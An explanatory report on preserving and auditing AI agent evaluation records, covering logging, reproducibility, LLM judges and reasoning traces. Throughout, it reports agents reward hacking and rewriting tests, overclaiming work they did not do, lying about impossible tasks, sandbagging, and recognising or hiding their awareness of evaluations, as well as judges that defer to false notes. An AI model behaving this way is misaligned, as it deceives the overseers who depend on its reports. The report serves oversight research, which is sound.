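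Storage is one reason for the default. The harness normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds one message, a 1,000-step run sends about 500,000 messages, only 1,000 of them distinct. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file more tightly. UK AISI reports that typical agent logs shrink to about a tenth of their former size, and longer ones shrink even more. Evaluators now have less reason to discard transcripts to save space.

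Bugs in Inspect, as well as its settings, can leave gaps in a log. A recent fix to Inspect addressed a bug that had let agent commands bypass the transcript. The record should therefore include the harness version, so that an auditor who learns of such a bug can work out which evaluations it affected.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces as it runs, and many companies use such records to find faults in their products. Its defaults record much less. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a "span" describes one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. By default, the span for a model call includes the model's name, the settings, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped, but not the instructions, input or output. The span for a tool call includes the tool's name, an identifier and the type of any error,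 while the inputs and results are optional. The standard lists no field in the tool-call span for a permission or an approval.

If the office evaluation had relied on these defaults, the record of run 137 would show that the agent called a file tool and a command tool several times each. An auditor couldn't learn which file it opened or whether it logged in as the administrator, and so couldn't tell in any run whether the agent had followed the rules. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes also includes fields for an evaluation's name, its score and a label such as "pass". A company could therefore keep every grade but almost none of the evidence needed to check them.

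These defaults make sense because inputs and outputs take up space and, in a live product, often contain private information. OpenTelemetry offers two alternatives. A company can record the content in the span, which the standard suggests for settings such as testing before release, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference in the span. Either would suit an evaluation with invented data if the messages are kept in full, but the standard also permits shortening them. The conventions are still in development and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now have a separate repository, so the defaults may change.

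*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 11 agent products and one benchmark harness, and found more encouraging results on what tools can capture. Eleven of the 12 capture tool output, nine capture file changes and seven keep structured logs. Only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, require evidence such as a passing test before they accept the agent's work as finished.

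The survey shows that products normally capture actions and results. It doesn't show that the records would survive long enough for an audit, because Ng and colleagues scored features, not the logs of real runs. They also didn't score whether each product records permissions and approvals, the fields that the email example depends on. Nian and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier tools, benchmarks and frameworks and concluded that none covered all five dimensions. Context and integrity were the weakest. They judged each work by what its paper specifies, so they would have missed any undocumented feature.

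### Why analysts delete what auditors need

Even a complete log can lose its value as evidence when someone prepares it for analysis. Dubois and colleagues say analysts may have to drop incomplete runs, filter out personal information and convert logs to a standard format. In Inspect's documentation, UK AISI also tells users to check that a log has the status "success" before they analyse the results, and an example in *Log Dataframes* loads only successful logs, which leaves out unfinished evaluations.

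This advice is sensible for comparing scores, because a run that stopped after two steps due to a network failure doesn't measure the agent's ability. For an auditor, however, the reason a run stopped may matter most. An agent that deletes the wrong files can crash its own sandbox, so the worst behaviour may be concentrated in the runs that a filter removes.

Removing personal information can also remove evidence that an audit needs. If an analyst replaces every email address with the same placeholder, nobody can check whether the agent wrote to the right customer. Giving each address its own consistent code would preserve that check and still hide the addresses. Standardising formats can lose information too, for example by turning "not recorded" and "none" into the same blank cell.

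Repairing a crashed evaluation can also lose evidence. Inspect has a command that recovers the log of a crashed evaluation from temporary storage. By default, it writes a new file and keeps the events of each run, but users can overwrite the crashed log or omit the events. They can also choose what to do with incomplete runs. How much the command can recover may depend on a setting chosen beforehand. UK AISI warns that a harness handling very many runs at once writes finished runs to the log less often, so an interruption may leave few to recover.

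When someone retries an interrupted evaluation, Inspect tries to reuse the runs that had already finished, so the same runs can appear in both logs. An auditor needs the first log to see what failed and the second to see the final results, but must count the reused runs only once. UK AISI advises giving each task a fixed identifier if the task order may change, because automatic numbering would then match old runs to the wrong tasks.

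If the analyst works on a copy, the full records remain available to auditors. Dubois and colleagues did this by copying their transcripts from a larger archive into a separate database. The evaluator should keep the original logs unfiltered, with restricted access if they contain private data. The evaluator should also save the filtering code with the cleaned copy and record how many runs the filter removed and why. An auditor of the office agent could then open the five crashed runs in the original logs and see what the agent had been doing just before the sandbox failed.

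## Can a run be repeated from its records, and is the seed enough?

An auditor who doubts a result may want to repeat the test instead of reading the old logs. To allow this, evaluators often record a random seed, a number that sets the starting point for a program's random choices. A simple simulation gives the same output every time it starts from the same seed, but an agent run rarely does, even when every recorded setting matches. How much that matters depends on what the auditor wants to reproduce.

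### Three kinds of reproduction

People use the word "reproduce" for three different checks:

| Check | What it can establish | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grade a stored transcript | Whether the grade follows from the evidence | Full transcript, final state of the sandbox, scoring code or rubric |
| Re-run the evaluation and compare rates | Whether a fresh batch of runs gives a similar result | Tasks, harness, settings, budget, sandbox image, access to the same model, and the original result of every run |
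| Re-execute one run token for token | Whether this model and these inputs produce exactly this output | All of the above, plus every raw model request, every tool response, the seeds, and the software and hardware that ran the model |

Re-grading takes the least work, because the agent doesn't run again. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes a system that stores the state of a simulated business before and after each run, along with the events, model requests and tool results. It can later reopen this evidence and check that it still supports the verdict. In a test with 30 completed runs, a separately written checker reached the same verdict as the system every time. Gao then altered copies of the evidence and found 36 faults that comparing hashes (short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes) missed. In such cases the files were intact, but the record linked them to the wrong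 run, task specification or seed, for example. An auditor who re-grades a run therefore needs the links between files as well as the files.

Re-grading also works on an agent's finished work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each finished program on how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. When they re-ran finished programs, the scores matched the originals to within about 0.0002. When they repeated the agent's work from the start, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as large.

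Average results are easier to reproduce than individual runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of one coding agent under one configuration. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some repeats and failed in others. An auditor who repeated that evaluation could expect a similar overall score, but not that the same test points would pass.

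### What a seed fixes

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around the model draws one at random. The seed fixes the random numbers used in those draws but not the probabilities. Suppose the software picks the word "read" whenever the random number is below the probability of "read", and the number is 0.60000. If the model computes 0.60001 in the original run, the software picks "read". If the model computes 0.59999 on the re-run, the software picks a different word, even though the seed gives the same random number.

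At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so the seed has no effect. The choice can still differ between runs when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, because their order can change.

On a shared server, a seed may not fix the random numbers a request receives, because the request can change its position on the server while the model is still writing the answer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the random number generator to each request for this reason.

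An evaluation can have other seeds, such as for the order of the tasks or for invented data. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use seeds to make the simulated services in their agent tests behave consistently. In the main experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, however, the seed number was only a label that no code read. They disclose this, but someone who found "seed 17" in a log might assume that it controlled the model. The record should state which component each seed controls.

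### Why identical settings still diverge

The tiny differences in probability come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the change in order between identical requests to batch size. A server groups requests from many users into a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many people instead blame the parallel processors that run the models, which may finish their work in a different order each time. The server would give the same answers if it received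 exactly the same set of requests again, but a single user can't control the other requests and has no record of them.

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

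A changed word usually matters more in an agent's output than in a biography, because the agent acts on what it has written. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software faults. They ran each agent configuration through the benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web development tasks changed between pass and fail across two temperature-0 runs that should have matched.

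Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the evaluation measures. With the same harness, one model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. A developer who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have tested a much weaker agent than the one people use.

### The price of exact repetition

Other groups have since confirmed that exact repetition is possible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of SGLang, a program for running models, with 50 trials per test. The normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always gave only one.

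The main obstacle to deterministic output is speed. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which a single request for deterministic output forces the whole batch through slower routines and cuts the server's output by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it periodically with a deterministic method and redoing any part that fails. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, which raised output by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* examined further training as a way to reduce the token changes that batching causes.

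Zhao and colleagues prove that their method gives the same output whatever else the server is doing, if the underlying routines behave as specified. Their test adds little to the proof. It covered 32 prompts on each of three models, with at most eight tokens per answer, which is too short to catch a difference as late as the one in the Feynman answers, which first differed at token 103. The guarantee also no longer applies if the hardware, the version of the routines, the number format or the division of the model across chips changes.

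An evaluator has to turn on deterministic mode before the original run. If the original ran on an ordinary shared server, later deterministic re-runs will match each other but may well differ from the original. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can plan to turn the mode on in advance, but those who test a commercial model through its public interface depend on the provider to offer it.

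### Preserving the agent's surroundings

Even a perfectly repeatable model will act differently if its tools return different results. Websites change, software packages are updated, and a command that prints the time gives a different output on each run.

Evaluators usually handle part of this by running the agent in a container, a packaged computer environment that they can save as an image and copy. An auditor can use a hash of the image to confirm that a copy matches the original. The evaluator must also keep the image, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

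An image does not preserve the outside resources an agent uses or the limits on its time and computing power. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, used fixed images in version 2.0 but let agents reach the internet. Its maintainers later found that outside resources had changed for nine of the 89 tasks. Another eight tasks gave the agent too little time or computing power to finish reliably by at least one valid method. After the maintainers repaired 28 tasks, the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, rose by 12.1%. They adjusted the limits on time, processors and memory again for version 4.0, and fewer runs ended in timeouts and errors. The record of each run should therefore include these limits along with the image.

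Liu and colleagues save a snapshot of the environment before and after each run. In the office evaluation, the snapshot taken before run 137 would let an auditor restore the project folder with the broken backup script, and the one taken afterward would show what the agent had changed. Neither would show a file that the agent created and then deleted during the run, so the auditor would still need the log of file operations.

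For anything outside the sandbox, the evaluator can save each tool response and return the saved copy during a re-run. This works only as long as the agent makes the same requests. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs began to diverge within the first 1% of their length, so the agent may soon request a page that nobody saved. Simulated services, such as those of Liu and colleagues, can answer new requests but may behave less like the real services. Saved responses are more useful for restoring a particular point in the original run, from which an auditor can restart the agent.

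### Six conditions for replaying a decision

Anthropic used restarts of this kind when it investigated its agents' attacks on real systems. This is counterfactual replay, in which someone returns to a recorded decision, changes one condition and sees whether the agent decides differently. Solozobov sets six preconditions for it:

1. The record identifies the exact model, including its version or checkpoint (a saved state of the model).
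2. It contains everything the model had to work with at that point, including the tool definitions and any relevant memory or policy.
3. It contains the seed or sampling settings, or acknowledges how far repeated runs may vary.
4. It specifies what any monitor could see.
5. It contains the permissions and policy in force.
6. It describes the environment and the effects of earlier tool calls well enough for someone to recreate them.

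The third condition makes the standard achievable because it does not require identical tokens. An auditor could restart the office agent from the moment it found the administrator's password, 100 times with the original rules and 100 times without the rule against using the account, and compare the number of logins. None of these restarts would have to match run 137 word for word.

The finding that none of the records Solozobov scored met these conditions is weaker than it sounds, because no record could have passed. The released program never rates the notes on policy and replay higher than "partial". Besides those notes, it checks only the model version and whether there is a reference back to the run. It does not check the other preconditions, and nobody attempted a replay. The three real records had no policy or replay notes at all and identified their models incompletely.

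### Keeping the tested model

Every re-run or restart needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into probabilities. If the developer deletes them, an auditor can still re-grade the old transcripts but can never run the tested agent again.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its evaluators can keep a copy and its hash. They should also record the software version, the number format, the hardware and how the model was split across chips, since Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only when these stay the same.

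With a hosted model, the evaluator may have only the model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but the hosting services chose which build of each model to run, and the researchers have no record of that choice. Gao's system saves the model name that the provider returns with each answer, which can reveal a substitution only if the provider announces it. According to *DiFR* (2025), a verifier could rerun the model and look for an exact match if the model, software and device were all fixed, but real services often use several kinds of hardware and software. Proving which model ran therefore takes other methods.

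A developer can make later checks possible without handing over its weights by guaranteeing that auditors may run the tested version, with the original harness and safeguards, for as long as anyone relies on the safety claim. An outside evaluator should get this commitment before the test, because it may be unable to get access after the developer retires the model.

### Sixty successes, then 52

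Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and an auditor with the same model and settings gets 52 successes in 100. The difference is 8 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

The observed difference is only slightly larger than that. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6, so the re-run neither confirms nor refutes the first result. (If both batches attempt the same tasks equally often, the true error is somewhat smaller, because the difficulty of the tasks does not vary between batches.)

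To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 points, each batch would need about 600 runs. The auditor can't solve this by adding runs, because the original batch will always have only 100. That batch's standard error is 4.9 points, so even if the auditor ran the agent a million times and got exactly 52%, the gap could still be due to chance. Small batches can also make comparisons between agents unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

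The transcripts may explain the gap without further runs. If a reviewer finds that eight of the 60 successes came from rewriting the tests, the original result should have been 52 and there is no gap. If the transcripts of the re-run show eight failures caused by a package that no longer installs, the agent may not have changed.

A re-run can also repeat the original mistake. METR halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 because reviewers found reward hacking in the transcripts. If METR had only rerun the test with the same scoring, the agent would probably have found the same shortcuts, and the new estimate would have seemed to confirm the old one.

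Rare behaviour may not recur in a re-run. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven runs with the highest scores. At that rate, ten new runs would have a 72% chance of containing no violations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the ten because they had kept and examined the final program from every run.

A re-run is better than the original records at showing whether the first batch was lucky, and it can estimate what the agent would do now, but it cannot establish what happened in a particular original run. If people dispute whether the agent logged in as the administrator in run 137, a thousand new runs without such a login would not settle the question, while the network record from run 137 could.

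## What must be kept of the grading and of the agent's reasoning?

Many grades require more judgement than checking a network record for a login. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, uses a language model to judge 90 of its 100 tasks because simple text checks grade notes, replies and edited files poorly. This judge can make mistakes, and an auditor can find them only if the evaluator has kept the judge's records as well as the agent's.

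### From transcript to grade

The harness first builds a prompt for the judge from instructions, a rubric and some part of the run. If the transcript is long, the harness may cut it into pieces or pass on only certain kinds of message. The judge's answer usually contains an explanation and a verdict, and a small program called a parser extracts the verdict. Some harnesses ask the judge several times and combine the votes, or use a threshold to turn a numerical score into a pass or fail. A person may then overrule the result.

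Any of these steps can change the grade, so the evaluator should keep the following for every graded run:

- the judge model, its exact version and settings, and the software that ran it
- the full prompt, including the rubric
- the exact input, with a note of anything the harness cut or filtered out
- the judge's raw answer, before parsing
- every vote, the rule for combining votes and any threshold
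- every human correction, with the old grade, the person's name and the reason

The judge's raw answer matters because parsers have bugs. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge grading 200 conversations about trivia questions. The results listed 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of the wrong answers. Their parser had searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside every "INCORRECT". They had kept the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

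Even the version of the software that runs the judge can affect its verdicts. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 runs from a simulated customer-support desk, 300 of which contained a deliberately inserted fault. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. When Mohammadi repeated its grading two months later with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software, 111 of the 400 verdicts changed. Only 8 changed for a judge that read every step.

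The same experiment shows why an auditor needs the judge's exact input, including its instructions. Four of the six fault types, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The judge that read only replies flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but had instructions to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

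A judge that reads only the agent's report cannot check it against what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool calls to check which files the agents had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. One agent said it had read all 240 proofs in a folder after opening one. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge the report and a computed list of opened and unopened files. An auditor would also need that list to check the judge's grades, because the judge never saw the transcript.

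Repeated verdicts on the same run show how consistent a judge is. Smyth and colleagues had their judge grade each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times from identical input. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of the runs, and most of the splits were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap. If every verdict is kept, an auditor can find these borderline cases directly.

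A consistent judge can still be wrong. In Mohammadi's test, a panel of three votes missed 42 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise, and in 32 of those 42, none of the three votes flagged the run.

The records should also show how the evaluator treated disputed runs. METR (2026) calculated a third time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours, by discarding the cheating runs instead of counting them as failures or successes. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding those runs left several of the most informative tasks without data. A reader can compare these choices only if the records list each run's original grade and cheating label separately.

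### Judging the transcript, the computer or both

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tests how the available evidence affects a judge's ability to detect harm. The study used the same judge model, harm definitions and reasoning effort throughout. One judge read the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message. A second could only inspect the computer after the run, with read-only tools. A third had both kinds of evidence. The runs came from a file system, a web browser and OS-Harm, a set of 150 computer-use runs that people had labelled for safety.

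The first two judges both gave a verdict on 127 runs in which harm had occurred:

| | Computer judge caught the harm | Computer judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge caught the harm | 66 | 10 |
| Transcript judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms and the computer judge 78%; together they caught 86%. In one run, the agent replaced a user's payment card with a decoy, but in the transcript this looked like an ordinary change. The transcript judge did better on several runs in which an agent obeyed a malicious instruction but left the computer unchanged.

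On OS-Harm, a single judge given both kinds of evidence caught 69% of the harms, while two separate judges, each given one kind, together caught 77%. Because the single judge already had an account of the run, it did less checking of its own, making 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1 for the judge that had only the computer.

Flagging a run whenever either judge found harm caught more harmful runs, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 15 among 86 harmless OS-Harm runs. The true increase may be smaller, because people labelled the OS-Harm runs from transcripts and could have missed harm visible only on the computer. Setia and colleagues used one agent model per environment and did not repeat the judging, so the percentages are rough and less dependable than the finding that the two judges missed different harms.

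An evaluator who keeps only transcripts therefore prevents later reviewers from using the better of the two methods. The evaluator has to keep both the starting and final states of the sandbox in a form that a judge can open and search. The computer judge missed one deletion because it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The evaluator should also store the two verdicts separately, because a person should read any run on which they disagree.

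Judges that can inspect the computer an agent used can still be swayed by a false note in their prompts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools for checking an agent's work, then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident verdict. That verdict was always the opposite of the judge's own. The judges reversed up to 40% of their previously correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run in deference to the expert. Even when the note was a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run, the judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

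Evaluators can create this problem by accident if they run a quick first check and pass its result to the main judge. In the office evaluation, telling the judge that a run had "passed initial screening" could lead it to miss violations. The rubric would still look sound, and an auditor would find the line only in the full prompt.

### Checking a judge against people

The usual way to measure a judge's accuracy is to have people grade a sample of the same runs without seeing its verdicts. In ShellBench, human graders reached a consensus on 278 sampled decisions, and the judge agreed with 250 of them, or 90%. Some agreement would occur by chance, because both the judge and the people passed most items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

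κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passed 198 of the 278 items and the people passed 202, so chance alone would produce about 60% agreement. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.75, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A judge's overall rate of agreement with people can hide the errors that matter most for a safety case. On ShellBench's safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so this judge raised too many alarms. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), two model judges had the opposite problem and recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that judges are generally too strict or too lenient.

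A judge's accuracy also depends on its task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on 200 instances from coding agents. The judges agreed well with the human labels on file reading, damage to the environment and excessive use of resources. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. The judge in the office evaluation has a similar task.

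Long transcripts may be especially hard to grade. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

If error rates vary like this, measuring them once and applying them to every agent can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs, but the first produces short transcripts and the second produces long ones. The judge never passes a failed run, but it passes only 85% of successful runs with short transcripts and 35% of those with long ones. The measured success rates will be 51% for the first agent and 21% for the second. An evaluator who validated the judge on short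 transcripts would divide both figures by 0.85, which gives the correct 60% for the first agent but only 25% for the second.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's runs. Their method starts from a prediction based on the judge's verdicts, then adjusts it using the errors found in the checked runs. If each run had a 10% chance of being checked, each error counts ten times. In simulations with four agents, this kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points, compared with 24.5 points for the single correction. Verifying such an estimate requires the human labels and each run's chance of selection.

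*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives a good example of small-scale validation. Two people labelled 60 items without seeing the judges' verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 items while developing the grading prompt, and people labelled the other 30 only after the prompt was final. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject no more than 15% of its accusations of lying. Each candidate judge graded everything three times. The chosen judge, GPT-5.1, had a kappa of 0.82 and changed one label between repeats.

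The separate second set matters because an evaluator can tune a rubric until it fits the first. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal judge labelled 99% of 400 samples correctly. They then reviewed the errors, refined one definition and compared the judge with the validation set again, so the second comparison was no longer an independent test. Their guide also names GPT-5 as the model they validated, but the next sentence credits the result to Sonnet 4. A stored record of the judge's version would show which model they used. An auditor needs that record because, as Dubois and colleagues advise, an evaluator who changes the judge model has to validate the whole setup again.

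For the office agent, validation has to show that the judge catches violations. The earlier upper limit of about 1.5% assumed that it catches all of them. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 3.1%, which no longer supports the claim of "fewer than 2%". To support that claim, the judge must catch at least 78% of violations. The 192 completed runs can't show whether it does, because they contain no confirmed violations. The company would have to use violations from other agents or plant some. Even a perfect score on 12 known violations would barely be enough, since a judge that catches 78% would get all 12 about 5% of the time.

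The company should keep these labelled runs for as long as it relies on the claim. Along with the transcripts, it should keep each person's original label, the final consensus, what the labellers saw and how it chose the sample. An auditor could then recalculate the judge's accuracy for long runs alone, test a newer judge on the same cases, or dispute a human label, none of which is possible with only a summary figure such as "90% agreement with humans".

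Some evaluators use a second model to check the first model's grades. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second judge reviewed suspicious positive scores against the transcript, the agent's finished work, the rubric and the first judge's explanation. It found 143 scores that the evidence did not support, most often in runs where the agent got stuck in a loop. The evaluators reset those scores to zero. The check covered only positive scores, so it couldn't find agents that the first judge had wrongly failed. The second judge's decisions also need to be recorded and validated.

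### What only the reasoning showed about GPT-5.5

The agent's reasoning trace is the other part of the record that needs interpretation. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving it an incentive to score below 50%. OpenAI reports that the model scored 99.6% and got every answer right in two other sandbagging tests. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

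The doubts about this result came from the reasoning traces. The model showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in 0% of the counterfactual samples without it. In some of the samples with the incentive, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

The answers could not have revealed this, because a model with no inclination to sandbag would answer correctly, and so would a model that recognised the test and wanted to look trustworthy. The counterfactual traces were just as necessary, because without them the 52% might have reflected a general habit of speculating about tests. The contrast suggests that something about the incentive led the model to recognise this test.

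If the two figures cover the same samples, the model answered correctly in at least 99.2% of the samples where its reasoning showed no sign of suspecting a test, because all its errors amount to 0.4% of the total. This is some reassurance that the good behaviour did not depend on spotting the test, but it assumes that a model that suspects a test will write this in its reasoning.

Apollo has warned against that assumption. Forkast, a news site, quotes its assessment of the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which says that a lower rate of written suspicion might mean only that "this awareness is less visible to evaluators". Apollo left open whether the awareness had fallen or had become harder to see, but Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide it. Its evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor, which is a visible behaviour and doesn't establish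 that anything is hidden.

Evaluation awareness occurs in models from more than one developer. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate that Apollo had observed by May 2026. To compare such rates between models, an auditor needs the traces and the grading records behind them, because someone has to judge what counts as "moderate or stronger".

### Hard evidence and soft evidence

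Ng and colleagues would give reasoning traces little weight. They call evidence hard if a fixed procedure can check it against something outside the agent. Examples are a repeated software test, a comparison of two database snapshots and a citation that someone can look up. Evidence is soft if its value depends on whether the model's own text is correct. On this view, a reasoning trace is soft because it is a self-report, and models do not always report what they did or why.

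The doubt is reasonable. Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning justified a conclusion the model had already reached. Anthropic also relied on Claude's written reasoning in its first explanation of its 2026 incidents, and later withdrew that explanation.

Reasoning can still be very useful for detection. A 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Mohammadi cites, found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning can far outperform monitors with access only to its actions and outputs. Reasoning can help a monitor even if some traces are dishonest, as long as suspicious reasoning appears more often in bad runs than in good ones.

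Suppose an agent sandbags in 1% of runs and admits it in the reasoning in 60% of those, and that similar wording appears by accident in 1% of honest runs. With these invented numbers, a run with such wording has a 38% chance of being sandbagged, which is a strong reason to investigate. A clean trace lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.4%.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what each side wants to prove. If the transcript is authentic, a program can confirm that a trace contains the words "deception eval". The trace is then hard evidence that the model wrote those words, but only soft evidence that it behaved well because it suspected a test. A safety case can reasonably use reasoning traces to expose problems, but it should not base a claim of good intentions on traces that contain nothing alarming.

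Hard evidence should come first where it exists. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Those reports can be shown to be false without the model's reasoning, since the task was impossible. Sandbagging is harder to prove from the output alone, because a deliberate mistake can look identical to an honest one.

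The value of a trace also depends on how the developer trained the model. If training penalises bad intentions in the reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training for GPT-5.6 Sol, and considers it reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Auditors therefore need the evaluation traces to be kept with a statement of whether the developer trained on the content of the reasoning.

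### The judge's explanation is also soft evidence

A judge's explanation of its verdict is the same kind of text as an agent's explanation of its actions. In one of Mohammadi's runs, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription when it had not. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported a confidence of 0.92. It missed 41 of the 50 replies with invented promises. In 11 of those 41, its explanation mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

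A judge can also give a sound explanation and a wrong verdict. Brown and colleagues tested two Claude judges, and in 67% to 75% of the correct verdicts that the false expert note overturned, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. In other cases, judges invented evidence to support the new verdict.

Explanations are still worth keeping, because an auditor can search them for such contradictions and for patterns. Setia and colleagues examined 31 harms that their transcript judge had missed in the file-system and browser tests. In 27 of them, the judge's explanation described the action as authorised, instructed or routine. This suggests looking for further errors where similar phrases appear, but counting the phrases does not prove that the reasoning they express caused the verdicts.

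Dubois and colleagues recommend that judges cite the relevant passages in their explanations, for instance by line number, because judges sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it does not. A program can then check that each quoted passage exists, but a person or another judge must still decide whether it supports the verdict.

### When the evaluator gets only a summary

Some providers return a summary of the agent's reasoning instead of the full text. The summary may be enough to follow the agent's plan, but it can omit evidence. If a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning had said only "the model considers the context of the question", it would have left out the reference to a deception test. An evaluator who found no signs that the model suspected a test could not tell whether the model had written none or the summary had omitted them. Rates based on summaries are also not comparable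 with rates based on full traces.

Other providers return the reasoning as an encrypted block that only they can read. The evaluator can store the block and later show that it has not changed, but cannot search it or give it to a judge. An auditor can use it only if the provider still has the key and agrees to decrypt it. Until then, it seems right to follow Solozobov's rule and count reasoning that outsiders cannot inspect as absent. The evaluation record should state whether the harness received full text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing, so that nobody mistakes missing reasoning for reasoning that showed no problems.

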